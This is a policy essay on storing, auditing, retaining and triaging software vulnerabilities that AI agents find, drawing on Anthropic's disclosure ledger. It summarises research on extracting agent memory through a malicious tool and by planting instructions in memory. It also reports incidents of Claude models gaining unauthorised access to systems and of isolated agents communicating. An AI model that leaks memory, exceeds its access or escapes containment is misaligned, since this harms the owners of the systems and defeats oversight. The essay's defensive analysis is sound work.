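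Some fields are easier to predict than others. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-P23DVQM2 · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) has a standard sentence in place of reproduction steps, because nobody had yet triggered the flaw. An attacker could guess that sentence, but not the detailed account of the code before it.

If a custodian committed to very short records without a salt, an attacker could easily guess their contents. Suppose each record contained only a project name and a bug type. With 680 projects and 100 types, an attacker could test all 68,000 combinations in less than a second and learn which projects had which kinds of unpatched flaw. A custodian that keeps only brief entries for minor candidates to store less should therefore always add a salt.

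A salt would also make stolen reports harder to sell. At present, a thief who copied one of Anthropic's documents could prove to a buyer that it was real by showing that its hash is in the public ledger. If Anthropic used salts and kept them in a separate system, the thief would have to steal the salt as well.

### What outside audits found

VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity has repeatedly compared the ledger with the dashboard. In June, Garrity (2026) noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic had added no findings for nearly three weeks. Ten findings had passed the 90-day disclosure deadline without being made public. This did not necessarily break the policy, which allowed extensions and a further wait after a patch. The FreeBSD flaw was also missing on 9 June, although its page now lists 2 June as the date Anthropic revealed it.

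*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the ledger had received only two bulk updates by early September. Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger* had said that the company published a hash immediately after an outside firm validated a finding. With bulk updates, a hash could wait weeks or months before outsiders could save it. Two entries for the encryption library wolfSSL suggest that Anthropic also recorded some dates in batches. *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* (Anthropic, 2026) and *ANT-2026-ZZY4987K · wolfssl/wolfssl* (Anthropic, 2026) have the same commitment time, to the minute, and the same reveal time, on 20 May, two days before the ledger went public.

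Garrity also found far fewer fixed findings in the ledger than on the dashboard, and the gap was still there in November.

| | Late May to early June | Early September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger entries | About 1,611 | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |
| Share of patched findings marked as fixed | 28% | 48% | 34% |

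Some of the gap may be deliberate, because Anthropic generally waits after a patch before publishing the details. That delay does not explain why its public lists disagreed. In September, the separate list of CVEs had 70 entries while the main ledger had 82. For GitHub's security advisories, which many open-source projects use to announce flaws, the figures were 49 and 77. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had used AI to build the ledger and had not reviewed it enough. He had no direct evidence, and someone updating several lists by hand could make the same mistakes.

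He also used the ledger to question Anthropic's claim that reviewers confirmed over 90% of the findings they examined, because withdrawn and duplicate entries outnumbered fixed ones by 247 to 202. This comparison is weak because an edited report produces a withdrawn entry even when the flaw is real, and many real flaws have no fix yet.

Anthropic has since corrected some of its figures openly. For example, it removed duplicates from its November totals. In September, only two ledger entries were marked as duplicates. Anthropic also changed the ledger's dates from Pacific Time to UTC, which moved some a day later, and replaced the label "Reported to tracker" with "Discovered or logged".

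The two records now almost agree on the number of reports. Without the duplicates, the withdrawn entries and the 193 findings awaiting a report, the November ledger has 5,083 entries, four fewer than the dashboard's total. An outsider can do this calculation only because Anthropic kept the hashes of the entries it no longer counted.

Old copies are still useful because the identifier listed for a flaw can change. In June, Garrity linked a flaw in the publishing software Ghost to a finding whose identifier ended in H5T8XKWR. The November dashboard lists the same CVE under an identifier ending in 69D8H6RP, possibly because Anthropic merged two reports of the same bug. If Anthropic followed its own rules, the old identifier is still in the ledger, and a reader with the June page would know to look for it.

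### Filling the gaps

Anthropic could extend the ledger to every candidate by committing to each one as soon as the model produces it, before anyone decides whether to report it. It could publish one hash instead of thousands by using a Merkle tree. To build the tree, it would hash each document with a salt, join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one hash was left. This takes 16 rounds for 37,966 candidates. To prove later that a finding was in the set, Anthropic would publish that document and 16 other hashes, which total about a kilobyte.

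An outside time-stamping service could then sign the final code each day, with the date and time, without ever seeing a finding. If Anthropic had sent such a service a hash of the FreeBSD report on 20 March, the date would not be in doubt. A custodian could use two services in different countries to avoid depending on the honesty of either.

Access to the findings needs its own log, in which each line would give the reader's name, the finding's number, the time, anything the reader copied and the colleague who approved the access. The log would leave out product names, because a thief could use them to choose targets. Each line would also contain a hash of the line before, so changing or deleting a line would alter every later hash. An administrator who controlled the whole log could recalculate the hashes, but if an outside service signed the latest hash each day, the administrator could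 change only the lines added since the last signature without being detected.

Such a log would have helped the CIA's investigators measure the Vault 7 theft. The review firms and any AI assistants would have to use it too. The log still could not detect someone photographing a screen, and it would not cover readers at the maintainer or on the mailing lists that receive a report before release. Trenchant put the person who stole from it in charge of finding the leak, so people outside the security team should also check the log.

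An outside auditor would have to check what hashes cannot prove. The auditor could open a sample of withdrawn entries, ask maintainers when reports arrived and compare the access log with staff lists. Most importantly, the auditor would need to test whether the developer had left out any candidates. Suppose it had omitted 1% of them, or about 380. An auditor who checked the commitments for 300 results chosen at random from the model's run records would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the developer had hidden only ten valuable flaws, the chance would be about 8%. A program that compared every run with the commitments would be much more likely to catch omissions, provided that whoever hid the flaws could not also edit the run records.

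The auditor would be one more person who could leak findings. That risk would be lower if the auditor read them on the custodian's machines and took no copies. The auditor would also have to watch deletions, because a custodian that deletes the details of minor candidates to protect them from theft can never open its commitments to those details. The auditor could examine a sample before each deletion, and the log would record who ordered the deletion.

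Each year the custodian should publish an account of the findings in its store, signed by the auditor. It would start with the number held on 1 January, add new findings, subtract those that were fixed by maintainers, proved false or were duplicates, and end with the number left on 31 December. The custodian should also report how many people could read the findings, how many leaks were suspected and why entries were withdrawn. The American intelligence agencies give such totals only to Congress, but a developer could publish the whole account.

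## Deciding what the AI system itself remembers

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by reading files, running programs and taking notes. Each of these steps can leave a description of a flaw outside the store, where its access lists don't apply and its log doesn't show who reads the description.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's agents search for flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container (a sealed-off environment on a computer) with no internet connection, then ask Claude to find a vulnerability. Claude reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to test the guess and writes a report with a proof of concept. A final agent checks whether the report is real and worth attention.

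### Where a finding can stay

Suppose a company runs such an agent on Norvane's router software, and the agent finds the flaw in the remote-management page. While the agent works, everything it has read and written sits in its working context, the text the model can take into account at one time. The provider's computers cache a processed copy of that text so they don't have to process it again at every step. The agent saves its test scripts and proof of concept as files, perhaps in a folder other agents use.

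An agent with a memory, notes or files it can read in later tasks, may write down that the page skips the password check. The software that runs the agent saves an agent transcript, the full record of what the agent read, wrote and ran. The provider may also log the prompts and answers to look for misuse. Months later, a developer might train its next model on the transcript, which could leave traces of the flaw in the model's weights.

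The times in the table come mainly from Anthropic's *API and data retention*, OpenAI's data guide for developers, and two Google Cloud documents, *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* and *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

| Place | Who can usually read it | How long it usually lasts | Whether the custodian can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
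| Working context | The agent and the people running it | Until the task ends | Yes, by ending the task |
| Cache | The provider's systems, which reuse it only for the same customer | Up to 24 hours at OpenAI and Google | It expires by itself; Google also lets customers turn it off |
| Shared files | Every person and agent with access to the folder | Until someone deletes them; up to 30 days in Anthropic's code-running containers | Yes |
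| Agent memory | Every later task that uses it, and its administrators | Until someone deletes it | Yes, but old versions can remain |
| Agent transcript | The agent's operators and administrators | Until someone deletes it, or for years | Usually |
| Provider's logs | Automated checks and, in some cases, approved staff | Often 30 days; up to two years for flagged content at Anthropic | Usually not |
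| Training data and weights | Staff who handle the data; anyone who can question the model | As long as the data or the model exists | The data, yes; the weights, not reliably |

Deleting a note may leave older copies of it. In Anthropic's agent memory, every change to a note creates a new version, and these versions remain after someone deletes the note, according to Anthropic's *Versions de mémoire*. An unofficial guide, *Claude Managed Agents*, says the system keeps versions for 30 days but keeps recent ones regardless of age. The custodian can find old versions and redact them individually, according to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, or delete the whole memory store.

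Transcripts can last much longer. Anthropic keeps transcripts from agents it hosts until the customer deletes them. Its compliance service also lets employers review transcripts from Claude Code, its programming agent, including sessions on employees' own computers, and stores them for six years by default. A researcher could wipe a laptop at the end of a project and still leave a copy that the employer's compliance staff can read.

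Google's CodeMender, an agent that finds and fixes flaws, retains less data. Google advertises "zero retention of source code data", but during a scan, its servers hold snippets of the code and records of the agent's progress for up to seven days. They delete the code within seconds of the scan ending and the remaining record on the seventh day.

### Transcripts as evidence and as a second stockpile

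If someone accused the company of attacking Norvane's customers, the transcript would be the best evidence of what the agent had done. It would show whether the agent stayed inside its container and who had given it instructions. It would also contain the faulty code, the reasoning that led the agent to the flaw and the working proof of concept, so a thief could get all of these from the transcript without breaking into the store.

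Providers want to keep their customers' traffic for similar reasons. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that criminals' use of stolen customer accounts is hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the case of an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop.

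Searching a program for flaws looks much like preparing an attack on it, so automated checks are probably more likely to flag vulnerability research than ordinary programming. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. If Norvane never fixed its router, a working attack could remain in a safety log for all of that time.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read these logs. When the company's automated systems flag something, only a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. This is stricter than what either company has published about its vulnerability store, but people the custodian didn't choose can still read a flagged finding.

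Both companies have also designed ways to check traffic without reading it. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, due to reach customers in stages from autumn 2026, let a customer keep the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automated systems look for signs of misuse over time and alert the customer's staff. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is similar, and OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan with the 30 days of storage that Anthropic required of business customers.

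Either system still leaves a second copy of the findings, now in the customer's cloud account. This is an improvement because the customer can choose who reads it, but someone who took over the account might get both the logs and the store. The custodian should therefore give the logs different keys and administrators from the store. An AI developer that searches with its own model needs this separation even more, because it is both the provider and the custodian.

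### What the providers keep

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider does not store prompts or answers after replying. These contracts are harder to get for the models that are best at finding flaws. The table compares ordinary business use with the programmes that give approved defenders access to stronger cyber abilities. The terms come from Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the guide to OpenAI's Daybreak programme and the Google Cloud documents.

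| Provider | Ordinary business use | Restricted cyber access | Zero retention with restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For most models, no storage of conversations by default, though some features need it | Mythos 5.2: at least 30 days | Only with Anthropic's express permission |
| OpenAI | Misuse logs for up to 30 days | Daybreak: approval does not include zero retention | Possible by separate approval; projects using GPT-6 Cyber must also set up Private Safety Processing |
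| Google | Flagged prompts for up to 90 days; customers with a master agreement are exempt | Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive): up to 30 days, inside the customer's environment | Logs remain, but Google has no right to read those of customers with a master agreement |

Google says its arrangement for master-agreement customers meets zero-retention standards, although the logs exist for up to 30 days. A custodian should count the logs as a copy, because they would be useful to a thief who broke into the customer's environment, regardless of what Google's staff are allowed to read.

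Anthropic is offering some customers zero retention until its new safeguards are ready. The offer lists the Fable models, which have extra protections against misuse for cyberattacks, but not Mythos. An organisation that uses Mythos to search for flaws should therefore expect Anthropic or a cloud company to hold its findings for a month.

Using Mythos through a cloud company makes it harder to know who has the logs. Anthropic says in its terms that the logs stay in Google's environment when a customer uses Google's cloud. But Google Cloud tells Mythos 5 customers that they must agree to share the data with Anthropic. A custodian would need a written answer from both companies to list everyone who holds a copy.

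### What agent memory is good for

An agent without memory starts each task with no record of the last one. It may spend hours on code that another agent searched yesterday and report the same flaw again. In November, more than a fifth of the entries in Anthropic's public ledger were duplicates.

Memory can also help an agent find related flaws. If Norvane's programmers forgot the password check on the remote-management page, they may also have forgotten it on the page that installs new software, and an agent that remembers the first mistake can check for it there. When Norvane sends a patch, an agent with the old proof of concept can test whether the attack still works and whether a slightly altered version gets around the fix.

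Memory has helped AI agents in other kinds of work. One customer quoted in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* said memory across sessions made document checks 30% faster. *PiSAs* (2026), a test of agents that serve several users, found that combining private and shared memory raised the completeness of their work by 14 to 25 percentage points. Neither result concerns vulnerabilities, but memory seems at least as likely to help with long searches through large programs.

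Much of this is possible without letting the agent remember a flaw. Anthropic already reduces repeated finds by giving each agent a different file to examine. A shared list of the files agents have searched, with the date and model used, would help reduce repeats across weeks. The list should include every searched file and leave out the results, because a thief could infer where the flaws were from a list of only the clean files.

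To check a patch, the custodian can take the proof of concept out of the store, give it to an agent for that one task and then delete the agent's copy. Finding related flaws is harder to do without memory, because the agent needs to know what went wrong. It could do this work in the same session as the original search, or in a later session with access only to Norvane's compartment.

### How memory leaks

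*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) considered an attacker who can only ask an agent ordinary questions. The attacker words each question so that the agent looks up old records and repeats them, and varies the questions to reach different parts of the memory. Many services have since given each user a separate memory, so one user can't question the agent about another's records.

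Separate memories don't protect against a malicious tool. A tool is a program the agent can call, such as a web search. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, gave an agent 200 records of medical conversations and access to a tool they controlled. The tool's replies steered the agent towards one subject after another, and the agent sent the tool the matching records in its next requests.

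When 200 user requests triggered the tool, the researchers recovered 80% of the records from an agent built on GPT-5-mini. The best of the earlier methods they adapted for comparison recovered 30%. In a more realistic test with only 20 triggers, they still recovered 47% by leaving instructions in the agent's memory that restarted the theft later. A memory system that controlled and summarised what it retrieved reduced recovery from 80% to 55%, which would still be a serious loss.

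If an agent remembered 200 findings, an attacker who extracted 80% of them would get 160. If the agent could reach only an average compartment of six findings, the attacker could get at most six. An agent in a container with no internet connection, like those in Anthropic's searches, could not send anything to an outside tool. The danger is greater for the assistants that reviewers use afterwards, which often need to look up documentation or check a software version online.

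Shared memory can leak secrets without an attacker. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes an agent that learns one scientist's methods, saves them in a research group's shared notes and reveals the scientist's unpublished work when a colleague asks what the group is doing. A security firm that checked findings for two AI developers could reveal one developer's secrets to the other in the same way.

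Tests have found high rates of leakage from AI memory. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) ran 164 searches that a shared memory should have refused, and 43.9% of them returned forbidden information. The same search also failed in four of 28 cases where the user was entitled to an answer. In the *PiSAs* tests, information became visible to the wrong party in 15% to 28% of cases without memory and in 36% to 50% with it.

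Instructing an agent to protect private information does not reliably prevent leaks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents summarising meetings with several participants leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite explicit instructions. A filter worked much better in *AgentLeak* (2026), cutting leaks through agents' internal messages and shared memory from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task success fell by 4.7 points. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) found the same trade-off, as stricter filtering eliminated the quality gains that memory had brought.

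Vulnerability notes would be harder to filter than personal details. Software can often recognise a name or a medical condition, but a sentence such as "this function trusts the length in the header" looks like thousands of harmless remarks about code. The custodian would do better to keep such sentences out of shared memory than to rely on a filter to catch them on the way out.

Deletion is unreliable too. *GateMem* (2026) tested shared assistants in medical, office, education and household settings, including whether they forgot information when asked. No method combined useful answers with strong access control and reliable forgetting, and with some methods the assistants still revealed what users had told them to delete. The tests measured what an agent would say, so they don't show that the files themselves survived, though that would matter little to a thief who could question the agent.

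### A model that misuses its own notes

The agent itself may also misuse the memory. If a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) tried to break out of its container or into another company's network, a list of unpatched flaws would save it the work of finding one.

Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The incidents make it unwise to assume that an agent will use a finding only for its assigned task, though they don't show that a model used remembered vulnerabilities. A custodian also can't assume that agents will keep their notes private, because in August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR found that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another.

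Clearing a model's memory would not make it harmless, because a model good enough to exploit a flaw could often find one itself. But searching for a flaw takes many steps, which gives a monitor more chances to notice than the single step of reading an old note. The custodian also needs transcripts to recognise this kind of behaviour, so immediately deleting every transcript would be a mistake.

### Findings in the next model

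Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each promise not to train models on business customers' data without permission. Those promises do not cover what an AI developer finds in its own searches. Transcripts of successful searches are attractive training material because they show a model how to find flaws that people have missed.

Models sometimes repeat training text exactly. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) gave models passages from books and measured how likely the models were to continue with the exact next 50 tokens (words or parts of words). Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figure was 0.13%.

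A model memorises text more easily when it appears often in the training data, so a single report on Norvane's router would probably leave a weak trace, but a thousand transcripts about the same program, or dozens of duplicate reports of one bug, could leave a stronger one. A model that had only become more inclined to look at the remote-management page would be enough to help an attacker, even if it couldn't reproduce the exact words of a report.

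Information is difficult to remove from a model after training. One approach is unlearning, which is further training intended to make the model lose particular information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested models after unlearning and again after compressing them by storing their weights less precisely. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general abilities, the models showed about 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and about 83% after it, so the unlearning had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it.

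The safest course is to keep unpatched findings out of training data. This also benefits developers, because training on the findings would spoil them as tests for later models.

### What deletion costs a thief

A serious objection to deletion is that if Claude found the flaw once, anyone with the same model can use it to search again. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, gives an idea of what that would cost.

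Carlini and colleagues ran their agents on OpenBSD about 1,000 times for under $20,000. They found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered network requests, and made several dozen other findings. The search took two days, according to *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times.

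The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. If each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw, a thief starting from nothing would spend $20,000 on average. To be 95% sure of success, the thief would need about 3,000 runs, or $60,000. But one success is very little evidence, and rates from about 1 in 180 to 1 in 40,000 are consistent with it, so the average cost could be from $3,600 to $800,000.

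A thief who knew which file to examine would save most of that money. Each agent examined a different file, so the thief might need only a few runs on the right one, at $50 or less each. If the custodian deleted the proof of concept but kept the file name, recreating it would cost the thief perhaps a few hundred dollars. The custodian also has to remove the location or lock it away separately.

A thief who would accept any flaw in OpenBSD could also get one cheaply. If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding cost around $500. At that price, recreating Anthropic's 28,365 waiting candidates would cost about $14 million. Searching all 680 projects the company had sent reports to, at $20,000 each, would cost nearly the same. Both figures are rough, since OpenBSD is more carefully written than most software and many of the flaws found in it were probably minor.

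$20,000 is not much of an obstacle to someone who wants a single flaw, and a government could easily afford it. The Russian broker that bought Trenchant's stolen tools paid about $160,000 for each component, eight times as much, although those were closer to finished weapons. Deletion protects better against someone who wants the whole collection, or who would have used a free list but has neither the money nor the skill to search for flaws.

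It also makes theft easier to detect. Copying a file can take seconds and may leave no trace, but a provider that watches for misuse should notice a thousand runs of its model against one operating system. This works only if the provider guards access to the model as carefully as the custodian guards the store. The people who got into Mythos in April could have run such a search without paying for it, and so could anyone with a customer's stolen password. A thief who could run an equally capable model on private computers would have to pay for the search but would avoid the provider's monitoring.

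Providers have started to add such guards. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* allows only internal security teams to use its cyber model and requires phishing-resistant logins. It also requires partners to track how their employees use the model. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. A custodian could add a spending alarm so that a thousand runs on an unassigned project would stop before the bill reached $20,000.

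If the custodian deleted everything about those waiting candidates, it would also face the same $14 million cost to search again. If it kept only the file names, one $50 run on each file would cost about $1.4 million in total, though some runs would miss the flaw. The file names are therefore worth keeping, but in the part of the store that needs two key holders to open.

### A sample retention schedule

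A custodian could start from the schedule below. The custodian would keep full transcripts for 90 days, because the shortest precisely dated theft in the known cases, at HackerOne, went unnoticed for up to 80 days. After that, the custodian would keep only an action record, with the times, the programs that ran, the network connections and the names of the people in charge, but no code or reasoning. Keeping this record for three years would cover the roughly two and a half years that Trenchant took to discover its leak.

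A 30-day retention period would protect better against theft but make investigations harder. The custodian could keep full transcripts for longer once users had installed a patch, since the transcripts would then be much less useful to an attacker. If someone suspected a leak or misconduct, an investigator could order a halt to the deletion of specific transcripts, but would have to renew the order every 90 days. The documents behind public hash commitments would stay in the main store.

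| Place | What it may contain | Who may read it | When it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working context | Material from one project | The agent and the assigned reviewer | At the end of the task |
| Cache | Only what the provider needs to run the task, held in memory where possible | The provider's systems | Within 24 hours |
| Shared files | Scripts and proofs of concept from one project | Agents and reviewers on that project | Within a day of the evidence reaching the store |
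| Agent memory | Files searched, dates and models; no descriptions of flaws | Agents on that project | After a year; any note that describes a flaw within a day, including old versions |
| Agent transcript | The full record, encrypted separately from the store | Investigators, with a second person's approval | Full text after 90 days; action record after three years |
| Provider's logs | Prompts and answers, in storage the custodian controls if the provider allows it | Automated checks, then the custodian's own investigators | After 30 days; flagged entries when the investigation ends |
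| Training data and weights | Nothing about an unpatched flaw | Training staff, only after the patch and publication | If a finding gets in by mistake, remove it from the data at once and retrain from a copy of the model made before the mistake |

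## Reviewing thousands of findings with a human board

Deleting transcripts and old notes removes spare copies of a finding, but the finding itself stays in the store until people check it and decide what to do about it. Few people can do this work. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) warned in July that the US government is short of experts who can tell which flaws pose the greatest risk. Open-source projects face a similar shortage. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that curl was getting more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate, and that he spent almost all his days on them.

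An AI developer with thousands of findings therefore can't put each one before a committee of experts. It has to work out which decisions need a committee and how to handle the rest.

### Checking, ranking and deciding

Suppose an AI developer's model reports the flaw in Norvane's router. An analyst checks whether the flaw is real by running the proof of concept against one of the routers. The analyst then ranks its urgency, which depends on how many people own the router, whether attackers can reach it from the internet and what the flaw would let them do. These two steps make up triage. Somebody also has to decide whether to report and publish the flaw on the normal schedule, delay, or keep it secret. That decision needs different people and different evidence from triage, though holders can easily merge the two.

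| Job | Question | Evidence | Who can do it | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Is the flaw real? | A test that reproduces it | A security analyst | A false report wastes a maintainer's time; a wrongly rejected flaw stays open |
| Ranking | How soon should someone deal with it? | Who uses the software, what an attacker needs, what they would gain | An analyst who knows the software, or its maintainer | A serious flaw waits behind trivial ones |
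| Deciding | Disclose on schedule, delay or retain? | Who would suffer from disclosure, and who from waiting | People who can speak for those at risk | Users stay exposed without knowing it, or attackers learn of the flaw before a patch exists |

The decision to disclose, delay or retain is the only equities decision, because it is the only one in which people's interests conflict. A board has no special skill at the other jobs, such as determining whether a router skips a password check, which a vote can't settle.

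Anthropic already does most of this work without a committee. Its policy determines whether to tell the maintainer about a confirmed flaw, so its outside reviewers don't consider that question.

Keeping the jobs apart also makes it harder to retain a flaw accidentally or secretly. If an analyst ranks the Norvane flaw so low that nobody reports it for five years, Norvane's customers are as exposed as if a board had voted to keep it secret.

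In a case from October 2026, two members of a cyber-defence group led by OpenAI independently found a critical vulnerability in PHP, the programming language behind tens of millions of web applications. It let an attacker take control of a machine running PHP, so nobody doubted that it was urgent. Even with triage this easy, it was hard to decide whether to warn users before the patch was ready.

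Defenders got 18 hours' notice so they could prepare to install the patch immediately. But somebody accidentally released a video of the attack, and others used AI to work out the flaw from it, according to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*. The details were public more than 12 hours before the patch was due. Governments had advised organisations to disconnect affected systems, and several European government websites went offline.

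The early warning gave defenders time to prepare, but it also showed attackers where to look. A board could usefully have discussed beforehand whether to give it. But once the video was out, somebody had to decide within hours whether to release the patch early, so a board that meets weekly also needs a member on call with the power to act.

### The time a board would need

Anthropic's six outside firms reviewed 6,376 findings in about a year, roughly 17 a day. At that pace, they would need about four and a half years to review the 28,365 candidates that nobody has reviewed or reported, even if the models found nothing more. Since May, the firms have sped up to about 27 a day, which would cut the wait to just under three years. The work consists of checking and ranking findings, so Anthropic could shorten the wait further by paying for more analysts.

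Adding members to a board doesn't speed it up in the same way, because they all have to hear the same case. At 20 minutes per finding, a board would need about 2,000 hours of meetings to review the 6,009 confirmed findings, which would take 19 years at two hours a week. New cases would also arrive faster than the board could hear them. The firms confirm about 26 findings a day, which would need nearly nine hours of meetings every day.

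The table shows how much the workload falls if only some of the 6,009 findings reach the board, assuming two hours of meetings a week.

| Findings that reach the board | At 20 minutes each | At one hour each |
|---|---|---|
| All 6,009 | 19 years | 58 years |
| 10%, or about 600 | Nearly two years | Nearly six years |
| 5%, or about 300 | 50 weeks | Nearly three years |
| 1%, or about 60 | 10 weeks | 30 weeks |

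Each year, the board could hear only about one in twenty of the new findings if each took 20 minutes. A contested case would probably take an hour or more, since the members would have to consider who uses the software, whether a patch would reach those users and what attackers might already know. If every case took that long, the board could hear fewer than one in fifty. Delays that came up for renewal would take up some of the same time.

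### How far AI can sort the findings

AI could do some of the triage. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports that Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse, is preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI system to sort submissions and flag those that need closer attention. How much a custodian can rely on such a system depends on whether it checks findings or ranks them.

Claude is good at finding faulty code. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, though Anthropic warns that a firm may sometimes accept or reject a finding in error. Anthropic's free scanner had a similar rate on curl in November. Of its 45 reports, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem of some kind, but the curl team accepted only five as vulnerabilities.

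The disagreement is mostly about whether a bug matters to security. Stenberg wrote that the reports were of high quality but much too often described bugs as vulnerabilities. The curl team classed 80% of them as ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports it had received from all sources earlier in the year. Curl's higher bar explains some of the difference.

An earlier scan of curl had a similar result. In May, someone with access to Mythos ran it on about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent the team a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. As Stenberg recounts, the security team spent several hours on them and accepted one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Three were false positives, because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that Mythos had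 not called vulnerabilities, and hardly any were mistaken.

Garrity thought the rest of Anthropic's ledger fitted this pattern, and listed questions that maintainers are better placed to answer, such as whether an attacker can reach the faulty code and whether the project ever promised to protect against that kind of attack. Curl is an unusual test because developers and outside auditors have searched it so thoroughly that few serious flaws remain. Maintainers of a less carefully maintained project would probably confirm more of Claude's reports. But an AI system's "confirmed" label should not count as the human check.

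Claude's severity ratings are less reliable than its bug-finding. Anthropic reported that by May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% of these to be real, but only 62.4% to be both real and of high or critical severity.

Maintainers disagreed with Claude even more. In September, Garrity looked at the ledger entries that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. The maintainers must therefore have given a lower rating to at least 44% of the findings that Claude called high or critical.

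The maintainers may not always be right. They know how people use their software, but a lower rating also means less urgent work for them. The ledger omits the detailed scores behind each rating, so outsiders can't trace the source of the disagreement. Garrity suspected that Claude was working from a generic prompt rather than one written by a severity specialist. If so, better instructions might remove much of the disagreement.

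Rating flaws too high wastes a lot of reviewers' time. In May, Mythos Preview rated 27% of its candidates high or critical. If that share held and candidates kept arriving at 91 a day, about 25 a day would be rated high or critical, and reviewing them would use nearly all of the firms' 27 daily reviews. If Claude gave only the 62.4% of those ratings that reviewers uphold, there would be about 15 a day, leaving 12 daily reviews for the backlog.

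Rating a serious flaw too low is more dangerous, because the flaw could go unexamined for years. In the set that Garrity examined, Claude had rated 8.5% of the findings below high, so this could have happened to at most that share. In curl's November batch, the team did not raise any of the 44 low ratings. Neither result is very reassuring, because the outside firms look at high and critical findings first and curl is only one project. There is little evidence about the thousands of minor-looking candidates that nobody has opened.

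An accurate low rating can also understate the risk, because attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA who now advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that four low-level flaws can together equal a high-severity one. He thought Microsoft, which was fixing critical and important bugs first, might be underestimating its risk. Of the more than 600 bugs Microsoft patched on 14 July, only seven were of low or moderate severity, and hackers were already exploiting one of the seven.

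Nguyen wants companies to assign enough staff to patch flaws of every severity. Microsoft could perhaps afford the staff, but curl could not. Jay Gazlay, who manages vulnerabilities at CISA, takes nearly the opposite view, that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored." He wants proof that attackers can exploit a flaw, and would give priority to systems exposed to the internet. But he also said his own team had used a leading AI model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only interrupt a service, into one that let an attacker run commands.

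Both men could be right, because most flaws never matter and nobody can reliably pick out the ones that will. Michael Daniel said in AFP's *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that attackers have historically exploited 5% or 6% of vulnerabilities. At that rate, they would eventually use 300 to 360 of Anthropic's 6,009 confirmed findings, about as many as a weekly board could discuss in a year. The number would be about 14 at the 0.23% rate that Google's researchers observed for flaws published in 2026, but those flaws have had less time to attract attackers.

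The security company Rapid7 proposes that vulnerability records also include whether an AI system has shown that the flaw is exploitable, whether it could form part of an exploit chain, and whether attackers can reach the faulty code. Rapid7 notes that a common system for predicting attacks is based on attackers' past behaviour, which may not reflect what they can now do with AI. A reviewer could rank the Norvane flaw much better with these facts than with only the label "high".

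A custodian should therefore use AI to rank findings for human review, but shouldn't let it close a finding as harmless without a human check. The AI can raise a finding's rank whenever it finds a working exploit or a possible chain. It should examine all the open findings in a product together, because it could miss a chain by reading them separately. It can do this inside one project's compartment, without access to the rest of the store.

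### Keeping routine findings away from the board

Better sorting shortens the wait for a human reviewer, but the board would still be overwhelmed if it had to approve every confirmed finding. The most effective remedy is the rule already sketched for a developer's board, which makes disclosure the default and requires a meeting only for exceptions.

This rule is difficult to apply to a large backlog, such as the 4,147 findings that Anthropic has confirmed but not sent through its reviewed route. If the board treated each of these late reports as a request for delay, it would need almost 1,400 hours of meetings, or 13 years at two hours a week. The board should instead consider the queue as a whole, including which reports go first and whether the developer must hire more staff or scan less software.

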